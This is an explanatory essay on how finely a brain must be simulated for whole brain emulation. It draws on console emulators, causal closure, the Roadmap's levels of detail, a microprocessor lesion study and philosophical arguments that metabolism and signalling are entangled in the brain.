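# How finely must a brain be simulated? The missing split between program and hardware, and what it costs in computation

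## Programs, emulators and the levels at which a brain can be described

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a brain in detail and use the scan to build a software model that behaves as the original would. Neuroscientists want such models for experiments that are hard to do on living tissue, and some advocates hope for copies of particular people. The field is young, and Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, counts no existing model as fully accurate, not even for a worm with 302 neurons. Every model leaves something out, and the size of the computer it needs depends largely on how much it can safely leave out.

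The word "emulation" comes from computing. A familiar example is the games-console emulator, a program that lets an ordinary PC play games written for an old console. The emulator takes the game's stored instructions one at a time, works out how each would have changed the bits in the console's memory, and makes the same change to a copy of that memory on the PC. It does not model the voltages on the console's circuit board. The Carboncopies Foundation, a group that works on brain emulation, uses the same example in its workshop notice *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* (2020). The notice says that a Nintendo emulator has to get the bitwise operations and the input and output right, but that the original chips and the quality of their silicon should not matter.

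### Why the emulator can leave out the electronics

Engineers build computers in layers. The top layer is the program, a list of instructions such as "add these two numbers" or "jump back four instructions". The instructions that a type of processor accepts make up its instruction set. Logic gates, small circuits that compute elementary functions such as AND and OR, carry out the instructions. The gates are made of transistors, which are electronic switches. Each layer needs one beneath it but would work just as well on a different one, according to a blog post from The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society. Processor makers have used this for decades. According to an essay in the same journal, most modern processors accept much the same instructions as their predecessors but execute them so differently that they run millions of times faster.

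Which physical properties matter depends on how the designer encoded the symbols. The blog post describes two hypothetical machines, one that stores symbols magnetically on a tape and another that stores them as colours on a strip of paper. Both tapes have a colour and magnetic properties, but each machine stores symbols in only one of these properties. Someone who found such a tape without the designer's notes would not know which property to copy.

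The layers are separable because of a property called causal closure. A level of description is causally closed if one can predict its later states from its earlier states and inputs, without any detail from lower levels. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. They define closure by intervention, so a level is closed if setting its large-scale variables is enough to guarantee what other large-scale variables will do.

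Their mathematics starts from a microscopic process X and a coarse summary of it, Z = f(X). For a console, X would be the full physical state of the circuits and Z the bits in memory. There are two ways to forecast Z, from its own past or from the whole past of X, and in general the second is better because it has more to go on. Sometimes, though, the two forecasts agree:

P(future of Z | past of Z) = P(future of Z | past of X)

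In that case, anyone interested only in Z can discard the microscopic record X, because it adds nothing. Inputs do not violate closure. A player's button press changes the state of the game, but it enters at the level of the program, where the emulator handles it.

Closure is almost never perfect. EuanMcLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, treats it as a matter of degree. One reader replied with the example of a wiring fault that affected a laptop's behaviour, although nobody would include the wiring in an abstract model of a laptop. Hardware details occasionally matter in console emulation too. In Ars Technica's *Accuracy takes power* (2011), the developer of the Super Nintendo emulator bsnes explains that most games seem to run normally even when the emulator's timing is off by as much as 20 percent. *Speedy Gonzales*, one of the few exceptions,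 appears fine for hours and then locks up at a switch in stage 6-1 unless the emulator reproduces a rare quirk of the hardware.

Such fidelity takes much more computing power. For the older Nintendo console, the favourite emulator of the late 1990s needed a processor of about 25 MHz, while a far more faithful successor needed 1.6 GHz, or 64 times the clock speed. The developer's rule of thumb is that doubling the accuracy halves the speed. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of speed depends on what the user wants. According to mGBA (2017), the website of another emulator project, a large part of the community thought the inaccurate ZSNES "good enough" for years, but any inaccuracy is a problem for speedrunners, who compete to finish games fastest.

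Some early arcade machines had no program. *Pong* (1972) was a fixed circuit, and changing a rule of the game meant resoldering the board. According to Recalbox, a retro-gaming project, the emulator DICE has no code to interpret, so it simulates the circuit gate by gate, down to the analogue video signal. Boris (2007) took the same approach in *DiscreteSIM 1.0* for the same reason. He adds that a program that merely imitates how the game looks and plays is prone to error, because few people have the original hardware to compare it with. The Emulation General Wiki calls DICE's method "very system-intensive" and recommends at least a mid-range gaming PC. *Pong* therefore takes more computing to emulate than many later and much richer games, only because it has no program to extract. A modeller who has a brain but no program for it is in much the same position as DICE's programmers.

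### Emulation, simulation and scale separation

The field's vocabulary goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that grew out of a 2007 expert workshop. People in the field call it the Roadmap. In its terms, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. An emulation has all the relevant properties of the original, and a simulation has only some of them.

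A footnote gives a stricter version. Let the original have a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and let it produce outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X and its own rule F. If the model starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance, it simulates the original. It is an emulation if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. (Neuroscientists also use "simulation" loosely for any computer run of a brain model, and the context usually makes clear which sense they mean.)

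*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and gives a good example of it. A large language model, a program that learns to continue text, may well reproduce a person's style and opinions if it is trained on their diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far less information than the writer's brain, so very different internal states could have produced the same pages.

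Sandberg and Bostrom point out that chaos is a problem for the strict definition. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow until model and original have nothing in common, and even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Taken literally, the definition would therefore rule out any model of a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom respond that brains work despite a good deal of noise, so a model whose errors are smaller than this noise would follow a course that is, for practical purposes, indistinguishable from one the original might have taken. An emulation in this looser sense has to stay within the range of what the person could have thought, but need not reproduce their exact train of thought.

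For a computer, "all the relevant properties" are usually the stored bits and the operations on them, but they can vary even within one machine. An emulator can use the PC's own processor to do a mathematical calculation without reproducing the old machine's steps, but it may need to simulate the electronics in detail to reproduce an analogue video effect.

Sandberg and Bostrom's hopes for simulating the brain depend on scale separation, meaning that large or slow processes are insensitive to the details of small or fast ones, so a summary can replace the details. Their example is a laser, in which enormous numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field. On the large scale, this amounts to a handful of patterns of light, called modes, which grow and decay, and a physicist can simulate the laser accurately with the modes alone. Fluid turbulence lacks scale separation,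 and they say nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating the small scale in full. Computers have scale separation because the currents in the circuits and the logical operations are far enough apart in scale.

It is not known whether the brain is more like the laser or the turbulent fluid. The Roadmap lists several places where a cut-off might lie. A simulation might replace the chemistry of a connection between two neurons with a simple rule for how the connection passes on signals and changes in strength, or it might track the concentration of a substance instead of the positions of its individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom think a cut-off above the single neuron, at the level of small columns of cortex, is less likely. They report that experimenters could influence an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons. This is evidence against averaging over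 neurons, but it leaves open whether one may average over the molecules inside them. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if there were no cut-off at any level.

### What there is to copy

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called the axon. A fruit fly has on the order of 100,000 neurons, and a mouse has about 70 million by Schons's count.

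A spike is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron emits when its voltage passes a threshold. The simplest spiking models add up a neuron's inputs and produce a spike when the total reaches the threshold. A network of these model neurons is a spiking neural network.

Synapses are the junctions between neurons. At most synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving cell more or less likely to spike. The strength of a synapse can change with use, and neuroscientists regard such changes as a main basis of learning. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through what synapses.

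An ion channel is a protein pore in the cell's membrane that lets charged atoms through. As many channels open and close, they produce the voltage changes that make up a spike. Models of this process usually divide each neuron into many small compartments and compute the voltage and ion currents in each, so they are called compartment models.

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, are chemicals that alter how neurons respond to their other inputs, often across many cells at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, hundreds of neuromodulatory signals are known. Sensors exist for a small fraction of them, and most brain models omit neuromodulation.

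### Eleven levels and three goals

The neuroscientist John Fiala proposed a series of levels at the 2007 workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adopted it with some changes. The level of an emulation is determined by the finest kind of object that the model represents. From level 4 on, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds to it.

| Level | Name in the Roadmap | What the model represents |
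|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing described from the top, as in classic AI, with no biology |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas as working units, joined by the wiring common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Neurons or groups of neurons, each reduced to its average activity over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual neurons with their spikes, and synapses whose state changes |
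| 5 | Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, ion concentrations, voltages and currents, as in compartment models |
| 6 | Metabolome | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Also the concentrations of proteins and how active the genes are |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Also the way proteins join into larger assemblies |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell those assemblies sit, and the cell's internal geometry |
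| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Also the position of each molecule and its random behaviour |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

At finer levels, the modeller needs to understand less about what each part of the brain does, but the simulation needs more computing power. To write a working substitute for a whole brain area, the modeller has to know what the area does, and that is probably very complicated. The basic mechanics of molecules is well understood, but the computing power required grows rapidly at the finer levels, and level 11 may never be feasible. The data also change from a small amount of very complex information at the coarsest levels to huge quantities of simple information, such as the type and position of each molecule, at the finest. Most of the workshop's participants expected the answer to lie in the middle levels,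 but even these require very detailed scans. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, and a microscope needs a resolution of around 5 nanometres to image them clearly.

The ladder measures only how fine-grained a model is. Schons, who notes that the field has no official definition, sets a working standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation. Its grain is roughly that of level 5, with neurons divided into compartments, but it also requires interacting neuromodulators, which are closer to level 6. It further requires features the ladder doesn't measure, such as a virtual body and the growth and pruning of connections, and even a very fine-grained model could lack these.

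How fine the grain must be also depends on what counts as success. The Roadmap has a longer list of criteria. It begins with preparatory work, such as a complete scan and an inventory of parts, and ends with consciousness and personal identity, which Sandberg and Bostrom set aside as too poorly understood. Between these lie three goals that one could in principle test:

- **Typical brain activity.** The model produces a substantial range of the activity normal for the species, for instance the slow waves of deep sleep or the patterns of a waking brain.
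- **The full behaviour of a species.** The model shows everything that members of the species ordinarily do, and can learn what they can learn.
- **One particular individual.** The model's activity resembles that of the scanned brain more than that of any other, and most of the individual's memories and skills survive. With an animal, people who knew it should be able to recognise it.

A model can presumably reach the first goal with synapses assigned by statistical rules. Such rules are not enough for the third, because the scan and the model must include whatever distinguishes one brain from another of the same species. Researchers who disagree about the level required may have different goals in mind, so it helps to check that first.

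### The argument to be tested

The blog post from The New Atlantis turns the layers of a computer into four questions that, in its view, an emulator of the mind would have to answer. What is the mind's program? In what instruction set is it written? What in the brain serves as the hardware? And which physical properties of the brain are irrelevant? For a console, the manufacturer's documents answer most of this. For a brain nobody has answers to the first two, and the usual response has been to copy the biological parts instead. The reasoning behind that response, and behind its reputation for being expensive, can be set out in five premises:

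1. To emulate a system, one needs a level of description that is causally closed, at least closely enough for the purpose.
2. In a computer, the program supplies such a level.
3. No comparable program is available for the brain.
4. The modeller must therefore descend through the biology to a level that is closed.
5. Each descent costs more computation.

The third and fourth premises are disputed. "Available" in the third can mean either that the brain has no such program or that it has one nobody can read. EuanMcLean argues that it has none, because evolution had no reason to keep the mind's workings separate from the tissue. Rosas and colleagues want to settle the question by measurement. They argue that any system with a causally closed large-scale level can be described as running software, whether or not anybody wrote it. They see some reason to expect such levels in living things, because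 an organism has to control itself and its surroundings without using too much energy. Steering one molecule in a glass of water is almost impossible, but warming the whole glass is easy, and a closed level is one at which coarse interventions like warming are enough.

The dispute over the fourth premise is about how fine a level of detail the modeller must simulate, and whether a closed level exists at all. Leaving out a molecular process might ruin the model, or, as one reader objected to EuanMcLean, it might only remove a source of error from a system with plenty of redundancy. Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of essential variables "a strictly empirical question", to be settled by building models and comparing them with animals.

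## Copying the parts because the program cannot be read

A brain could run something like a program without anybody being able to say what the program is. Schulman (2009), in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, illustrates this with an office errand. A friend hires you to do a job for his boss but gives you only a long list of steps, each about as simple as deciding whether two numbers are equal. You can do the job perfectly by following the list. After a while you may work out that you are sorting something, but perhaps not whether it is books, addresses or names. The list is a causally closed description of the job, but it doesn't contain the ideas behind the job, such as titles and shelves.

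In most proposals for brain emulation, the modeller copies the brain's components and the rule by which each responds to its neighbours, and the computer applies those rules step by step.

### What the copyist needs to know

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that emulating a brain requires a database of all the necessary low-level information about it, plus the local update rules that change its state from moment to moment. For a neuron, such a rule might give the next voltage from the present voltage and the signals arriving at the synapses. The modeller has to know how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals, but not why it is organised that way.

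Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a theory that the brain binds concepts together through coherent oscillations. If the oscillations arise from the properties of neurons and their networks, a model that gets those properties right would produce them even if the modeller had never heard of the theory. Sandberg and Bostrom think it is entirely possible to know every component and interaction in the brain without learning how they produce intelligence.

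Emulating a system takes more computation when the modeller doesn't know what its parts do. For example, an engineer who knows that a circuit in a processor is an adder, which sums two numbers, can replace it with a single addition on the emulating machine. An engineer who doesn't know this must simulate each of the circuit's transistors, which takes far more arithmetic to get the same sum. Similarly, a modeller who moves down the Roadmap's ladder to a finer level of detail can know less about what the brain's parts do, but needs more computation to simulate them.

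Simulating a brain at a finer level still requires some understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that scientists can understand the components at the lowest emulated level well enough to simulate them accurately. Detailed models also tend to have many free parameters, which are numbers in the equations that somebody has to measure or estimate. In 2008 most models of neural systems were far simpler than the tissue they represented. The exceptions were small networks, such as the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion and the circuit in the lamprey's spinal cord that controls its movement.

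Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that building an emulation requires some functional understanding. Researchers need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and some knowledge of high-level phenomena to test the result. In practice, the two expect an emulation project to involve a broad understanding of many low-level processes, but far less than a full understanding of the mind.

*Everything and More*, an article on whole brain emulation in The Journal of Philosophy, objects that if an emulation must have all the brain's relevant properties, someone has to say which properties those are. Mapping the wiring between neurons is extremely hard but seems feasible. If finer details such as neurochemistry matter too, how to proceed is much less clear, and copying every molecule would be out of reach for the foreseeable future. The objection does not refute the copying strategy, but it exposes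 a weakness, because anyone copying the brain without knowing its program cannot use the program to decide what to leave out and has to find another way.

### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Better data might let neuroscientists read the brain's organisation directly. It is hard to tell whether their methods could do this, because nobody knows how a brain is organised and so the results can't be checked. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods on a machine whose workings are fully known. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and, in nearly identical form, in an early Atari games console.

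An earlier project, Visual6502, had removed the chip's casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced 3,510 transistors and the wires between them. The resulting simulator computes the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. It can boot *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated these games as three behaviours of one animal and simulated ten seconds of each.

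Computer engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers, which hold numbers, and the arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's standard methods would lead to anything like this description.

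They first analysed the chip's wiring with an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections. It found several types of transistor in one region of the chip, some with recognisable functions, such as storing a bit or inverting a signal. Physically, though, the chip has only one type of transistor, and the groups reflected a mixture of local and global circuitry.

Jonas and Kording next tried lesions, the equivalent of damaging part of a brain to see what the animal can no longer do. They disabled one transistor at a time, by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one, while the remainder, more than 1,560, made no difference. The transistors that only one game needed belong to simple circuits like adders, and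 which game fails without them is more or less incidental, so a lesion study that reported finding a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be mistaken.

Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, to imitate recordings from single neurons. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, much as some neurons respond to particular stimuli. They show five of these transistors, and none has a role directly related to the pixel's brightness. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated but the group as a whole was far from independent, a pattern also found in real neurons. The average activity of a region also looked like a brain signal, with rhythms. These rhythms were by-products of the computation, and Jonas and Kording learned little from them about the flow of information.

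Two other analyses came somewhat closer. Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to forecast another, correctly indicated that the instruction decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in *Pitfall*. The other analysis compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six patterns, some of which followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but knowing about them does not reveal that the chip fetches and executes instructions.

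Jonas and Kording offer several reasons for the failure. Booting a game involves many operations at once, and the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. The compression method adds patterns together, but transistors interact in ways that a sum cannot capture. None of the methods searched for large modules made of smaller ones. Better theory would also have helped, since a researcher who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

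The simulator ran the games. Its makers needed to know how the chip was wired and how a transistor behaves, but they didn't need a theory of what the chip was computing. This is good evidence that copying parts can work, but the conditions were unusually favourable. A transistor responds in a fixed and known way, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, all of them noisy, and no technique yet measures both how each cell responds and how it is wired. The simulator was also too slow to play a game for any reasonable length of time, whereas emulators that work from a console's instructions were playing games on ordinary PCs in the 1990s.

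The study also bears on whether the brain has a program. The chip was running one, but the standard methods did not reveal even the machinery that executes it. Jonas and Kording did not try to recover the code of the games, so how hard that would be remains open. If the methods would probably fail to find a program whether or not one exists, then their failure to find one in the brain is very weak evidence that the brain lacks one. It also gives no reason to think that one is hidden there.

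One objection is that a brain is not a computer, so the parallels between them are too weak to support any conclusion. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) mentions this potential criticism but still recommends testing methods on fully known systems, even trivial ones. The objection is part of a wider dispute. According to *The brain is a computer is a brain* (2021), neuroscientists frequently debate whether comparing brains with computers helps their science.

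Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains. Neurons are analogue, slow and massively parallel, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. But many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It is small and deterministic, has few modules, and researchers can run any experiment on it. This seems a good defence of the study as a test of methods, although a method that exploits some feature peculiar to brains might still work better on a brain. Their warning has more force against using the chip as a guide to what the brain contains. The chip has a program because engineers designed it to run one, and nothing about the chip can show that evolution produced anything similar.

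### From rules of reasoning to neurons

Schulman thinks that a series of failures drove artificial intelligence (AI) researchers who hoped to replicate the mind down to the level of the neuron. They had to decide which layer of the mind contains its program and which unit of the brain runs it, and by his account they kept choosing lower levels.

Early AI researchers took the mind's program to be reason and the brain's hardware to be irrelevant. In 1955 Newell and Simon created Logic Theorist, a program that proved many of the theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. By the late 1970s, however, it was becoming clear that explicit rules could not handle apparently simple tasks, such as recognising an object or understanding a children's story. Researchers turned to general techniques that learn from examples, which suggested that the mind's program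 was some unconscious learning process. Some of those who still wanted a thinking machine then proposed to copy the brain neuron by neuron. Schulman calls this a regression that offers the prospect of "achieving artificial intelligence without understanding intelligence at all".

He doubts that a simulation can safely stop at the level of the neuron. Replacing a neuron with a chip or software requires a specification of what the neuron does with its inputs. No designer can supply that specification, and observation can never make it certain. He asks whether a copy of a computer's processor would be good enough if it got 95 percent of its operations right, or 99.9 percent.

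Schulman also wrote the 2009 blog post in The New Atlantis that poses the four questions for an emulator of the mind. He was responding to an IBM simulation that the press had compared to a cat's brain, and he worked out its builders' implicit answers. They treated the neuron as the basic unit and everything below it as irrelevant. They also assumed that electrical spikes were enough to capture what a neuron does and that the program lay in the synaptic connections. He complained that they did not justify leaving out the rest. Even someone who doubts that the mind is a program can use the questions, because answering them turns a modeller's unstated assumptions about what can be left out into claims that others can test.

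In the comments, the physicist Mark Gubrud objected to the comparison with processors. He argued that a digital computer would crash immediately if it made one error in a thousand operations, whereas the brain works even though its neurons are very unlikely to be that reliable. Schulman accepted that highly faithful neuron models are probably unnecessary, but maintained that nobody knows how much fidelity is enough. Gubrud is surely right that a model neuron need not be as exact as a processor. But random errors differ from systematic omissions, so a brain that works with unreliable synapses might still fail in a simulation whose synapses never change.

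Schulman's historical account has held up less well than the questions he raised. In 2009 he wrote that children's stories were still too difficult for computers after decades of effort. *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal*, his 2023 article in The New Atlantis, explains why he changed his mind about what machines could do with language. One example is the question of how tall the president was when John F. Kennedy was born. Search engines used to answer 49 feet, the elevation of Kennedy's birthplace, but ChatGPT handled such questions with apparent ease. ChatGPT runs on an artificial neural network, whose "neurons" are simple arithmetic functions that do not copy any biological cell. Its developers thus succeeded with general learning techniques, without simulating real neurons.

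The descent was also less orderly than the 2009 essay suggests. Schulman recalls in the later essay that neural networks had already been the state of the art for twenty or thirty years when he was a student in the 2000s. He had also worked on Cyc, a project to write down knowledge of the world as explicit rules, and it was still going in 2023. Gubrud had predicted in the 2009 exchange that machines would imitate human behaviour without simulating brains.

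For someone who only wants a machine that performs the brain's tasks, this removes much of the reason to copy neurons. It helps less for someone who wants an emulation, which has to follow the causal steps of a real brain, because a network trained on text does not reveal those steps. But trained networks do support the copying argument in one respect, since an engineer can copy every number in a network and run the copy on another machine without being able to explain how it arrives at its answers. Jonas and Kording remarked in 2017 that researchers still lacked a true understanding of even these comparatively simple systems.

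### Why the first emulation may be the most detailed

Sandberg and Bostrom expect that early emulations may need a finer level of simulation than later ones, because researchers may at first have too little experience and too few test systems to know which elements are strictly necessary. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, the consensus was levels 4 to 6, but two participants thought elements of levels 8 and 9, which track assemblies of proteins, might be necessary at least initially. They suggested that a mature emulation could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics. The first emulation could therefore need much more computing power than its successors.

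A working copy would let researchers discover which details they can leave out. They could save the state of the full simulation, replace one mechanism, such as the chemistry inside a synapse, with a simple rule, and run both versions from that state with the same inputs. Chaos would soon make the individual spikes diverge, so researchers would have to compare typical patterns of activity and behaviour. If these differed by no more than the brain's own noise could explain, the simple rule could stay. The experiment is much harder on a living animal, because nobody can return its brain to an earlier state and few interventions affect only one process.

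The lesions in the microprocessor show how such tests can mislead. More than 1,560 transistors made no difference to any of the three games, but leaving them all out might still break the model, because two parts that can each be removed safely may not be safe to remove together if one is a backup for the other. Some other transistors were necessary for only one game, and a modeller who had tested just the other two would have discarded them. The test also checked only whether a game drew its first frame. Tests on a brain model would have to cover everything the emulation is meant to do, including learning, and run for long enough to catch slow processes. A short test would have missed the fault in the Super Nintendo emulator that froze hours into *Speedy Gonzales*.

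Until a working copy exists, modellers have to compare their models with animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with small organisms and combining complete connectomes, recordings of whole-brain activity, and data on how the brain responds when experimenters disturb it. These data can show that a model is wrong, but not necessarily why. The cause may be a missing mechanism or an unmeasured parameter. Adding detail makes a missing mechanism less likely, but it also adds parameters that could be wrong.

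## The view that biology leaves no clean cut-off

Some philosophers doubt that there is a level of detail at which someone copying the brain's parts can stop. Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that evolution has entangled the brain's metabolism with its information processing, so that much more than electrical pulses contributes to what the brain does. On the boldest version of this view, the brain has no program at all, because every description small enough to run on a computer leaves out something that changes the outcome.

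### Three conditions on brain software

EuanMcLean puts the case compactly in *Is the mind a program?*. He asks what a description of the brain would have to be like to count as the brain's software. He sets three conditions:

1. The description is simple enough for an ordinary digital computer on Earth to run it at the speed of a living brain.
2. It is causally closed.
3. It is sufficient for the mind, which for him means that it encodes every detail of the brain's conscious experience.

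A description that met all three conditions would be the software, and everything it left out would be the hardware. By his estimate, the first condition rules out any simulation at the level of atoms, molecules or biophysics. The second calls for more detail, because the description has to include everything that influences the outcome. He compares finding a level that satisfies both to walking a tightrope.

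His first candidate is the neuron doctrine, by which he means the idea that patterns of spikes alone govern the mind. A description of the spikes is simple enough to run, but he thinks the evidence is against it being closed, even with a lot of added detail.

Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), proposes a similar test for cognitive abilities, leaving experience aside. She calls a system practically medium independent if some formal description of it can feasibly run in a fundamentally different material and accounts for all the system's observed abilities. Today's artificial neural network models of brain areas meet the first condition but not the second. They contain no chemistry, for instance, and learn at very different rates from animals. A description that included every molecular signal might meet the second condition, but she thinks nobody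 could run it at the necessary scale. She accepts that neuroscientists have not settled how much molecular detail a model can leave out.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Drayson, whose objection Chirimuuta discusses, argues that to compute is to implement a formal system, which by definition does not depend on any material. In that sense, the brain's computations are medium independent however much chemistry they involve. Williams, in *Two senses of medium independence*, distinguishes between using the term for abstract mathematical objects and using it for descriptions that omit physical detail. Chirimuuta thinks many of her colleagues confuse the two. Neuroscientists can always write a model that omits the chemistry, but this doesn't show that the brain implements the mathematical object in the model. Even if it does, that is of little use when the alternative implementation would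 need "a data centre the size of Asia". Her practical question seems the right one for anyone who has to choose a level of detail and pay for the computer.

### What evolution had no reason to build

Engineers separate programs from hardware so that many machines can run the same program. In EuanMcLean's view, brains never needed this separation, because a brain only ever runs one program, the mind, so tying that program to the tissue in arbitrary ways did no harm. He thinks a mind that learns is still the same program with new inputs, just as a web browser is the same program whichever site it displays.

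This removes one reason to expect a separation, but there may be others. Rosas and colleagues suggest that organisms benefit from closed levels because these let them control themselves with fewer resources. Chirimuuta made a related point in a 2018 review that Cao quotes. Living systems keep doing the same things despite constant disturbance, much as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while the air inside it changes, so the important patterns may be easier to see at an intermediate scale than in single cells. Cao agrees that such descriptions would be desirable, but may disagree with Chirimuuta about whether any exist that a different material could also satisfy.

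The second argument is about energy. EuanMcLean notes that layers of abstraction use energy, and that neuromorphic computers, whose hardware imitates some features of nervous tissue, can be 10,000 times more efficient than ordinary processors. Chirimuuta explains the principle by comparing two ways of signalling with a forearm. A digital code uses two positions, up and down, and sends one bit. If the angle of the arm also counts, the same arm can send many more messages, limited only by how finely the observer can tell angles apart. This richer code makes better use of the arm, but it would be hard to transfer to a candle or a flag. Analogue computers exploit their components in the same way. According to a 1998 comparison by Sarpeshkar, which she cites, they can in principle use far less energy and far fewer parts than digital computers, although digital computers are better at keeping signals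 clear of noise.

A human brain consumes about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest, so evolution would have favoured brains that save energy. Chirimuuta draws on work by Sterling and Laughlin, who argue that local chemical reactions do most of the brain's signalling because they use little energy, and that neurons use spikes, which need more, for signals that must travel far and arrive at a precise time. On this account, a model that contained only spikes would leave out most of the signalling. She then argues that if the material details of the tissue made no difference to cognition, the brain would be wasting capacity it could have used, and that evolution would not have allowed such waste. Her earlier blog post, *The case against medium independence* (2024), generalises this to the principle that medium independence is never the efficient solution. *Energy requirements undermine substrate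 independence and mind-body functionalism* (Thagard, 2022) also uses energy to argue against the idea that a mind could run equally well in any material.

The argument gives a reason to expect that the brain uses many of its chemical details, but no way to identify them. The pressure to save energy also has limits, because an animal needs reliable signals too. Chirimuuta lists noise control among the things that restrict how many physical properties a brain can exploit. For example, the brain spends extra energy on spikes, which are standardised pulses.

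A system can be hard to move to other hardware and still have a program. Chirimuuta remarks in a footnote that today's deep learning models arguably depend on their medium too, because only specialised chips can run them at a feasible cost. Yet these models have programs, which engineers copy from one machine to another. A brain could likewise have a closed level of description even if simulating it on other hardware took a great deal of computation.

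EuanMcLean bases his third argument on how natural selection builds things. He imagines two software developers. Alice puts each new feature in a separate module, so she can change one without disturbing another. Bob has to finish by tomorrow, so he inserts a few lines into existing functions, and after many such changes every part of the code depends on every other. Natural selection doesn't plan ahead, so EuanMcLean expects its products to resemble Bob's code, with hardware and software entangled too, since it builds the tissue along with the behaviour.

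The philosopher William Wimsatt introduced the term "generative entrenchment" in 1986 for the way later features of an organism come to depend on earlier ones, making the earlier ones hard to change. Cao applies the idea to the brain, where many signalling pathways closely resemble metabolic ones. A cell that already uses a chain of reactions to manage its energy can also use it to carry a message. Wimsatt later called the result a "causal thicket", in which levels of organization are no longer distinct and no single scale is clearly the right one for a description.

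Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), gives the example of nitric oxide, a small molecule that diffuses through the brain. It affects both the plasticity of synapses and the distribution of receptors, the proteins that detect neurotransmitters. Neurons release it, but blood vessels and glial cells, the nervous system's non-spiking cells, also release it and take it up. A wiring diagram cannot represent this diffusion, so a model that includes nitric oxide must also include the positions of the cells and vessels. Godfrey-Smith concludes that the line between the brain's metabolism and its information processing is "porous".

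Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, replies that Godfrey-Smith fails in all three of his aims of explaining how physical processes support life, how life supports simple cognition, and how cognition in a living body supports experience. He attributes the failure largely to the nature of metabolism and its modularization. If metabolism is modular, a modeller might be able to replace each module with a summary of its inputs and outputs.

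The evolutionary arguments make a clean split between program and hardware less likely in a brain than in an engineered machine. But we can't infer from a tangled history how sensitive each part is to the others. Bob's program, for example, may be very hard to maintain and still run correctly in an emulator.

### ATP as fuel and as signal

Cells use ATP (adenosine triphosphate) to carry energy, but it also takes part in signalling, which is why Cao uses it as an example. If ATP only carried energy, a modeller could treat it like a console's power supply, which has to be on but doesn't otherwise affect the game. EuanMcLean, relying on Cao's account, counts four routes by which changes in ATP could alter the firing of neurons. Some go through astrocytes, a type of glial cell, and others through cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule that cells make from ATP.

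| Route | Effect on signalling | What a model must add |
|---|---|---|
| ATP carries waves of calcium from one astrocyte to the next | The waves modulate the activity of neurons | Astrocytes and their positions, the calcium inside them, and ATP in the fluid between cells |
| ATP outside cells breaks down into adenosine | Adenosine inhibits spiking | The rate of breakdown, the concentration of adenosine, and each neuron's receptors for it |
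| Neurons make cyclic AMP from ATP | Cyclic AMP modifies the effects of several neurotransmitters, and so changes the response to later stimuli in less than a second | Cyclic AMP in each neuron, the enzymes that make and destroy it, and the state of the proteins it acts on |
| Cyclic AMP helps to regulate the release of calcium from stores inside the neuron | Calcium changes how effectively a synapse releases neurotransmitter | Calcium in the stores and near each synapse |

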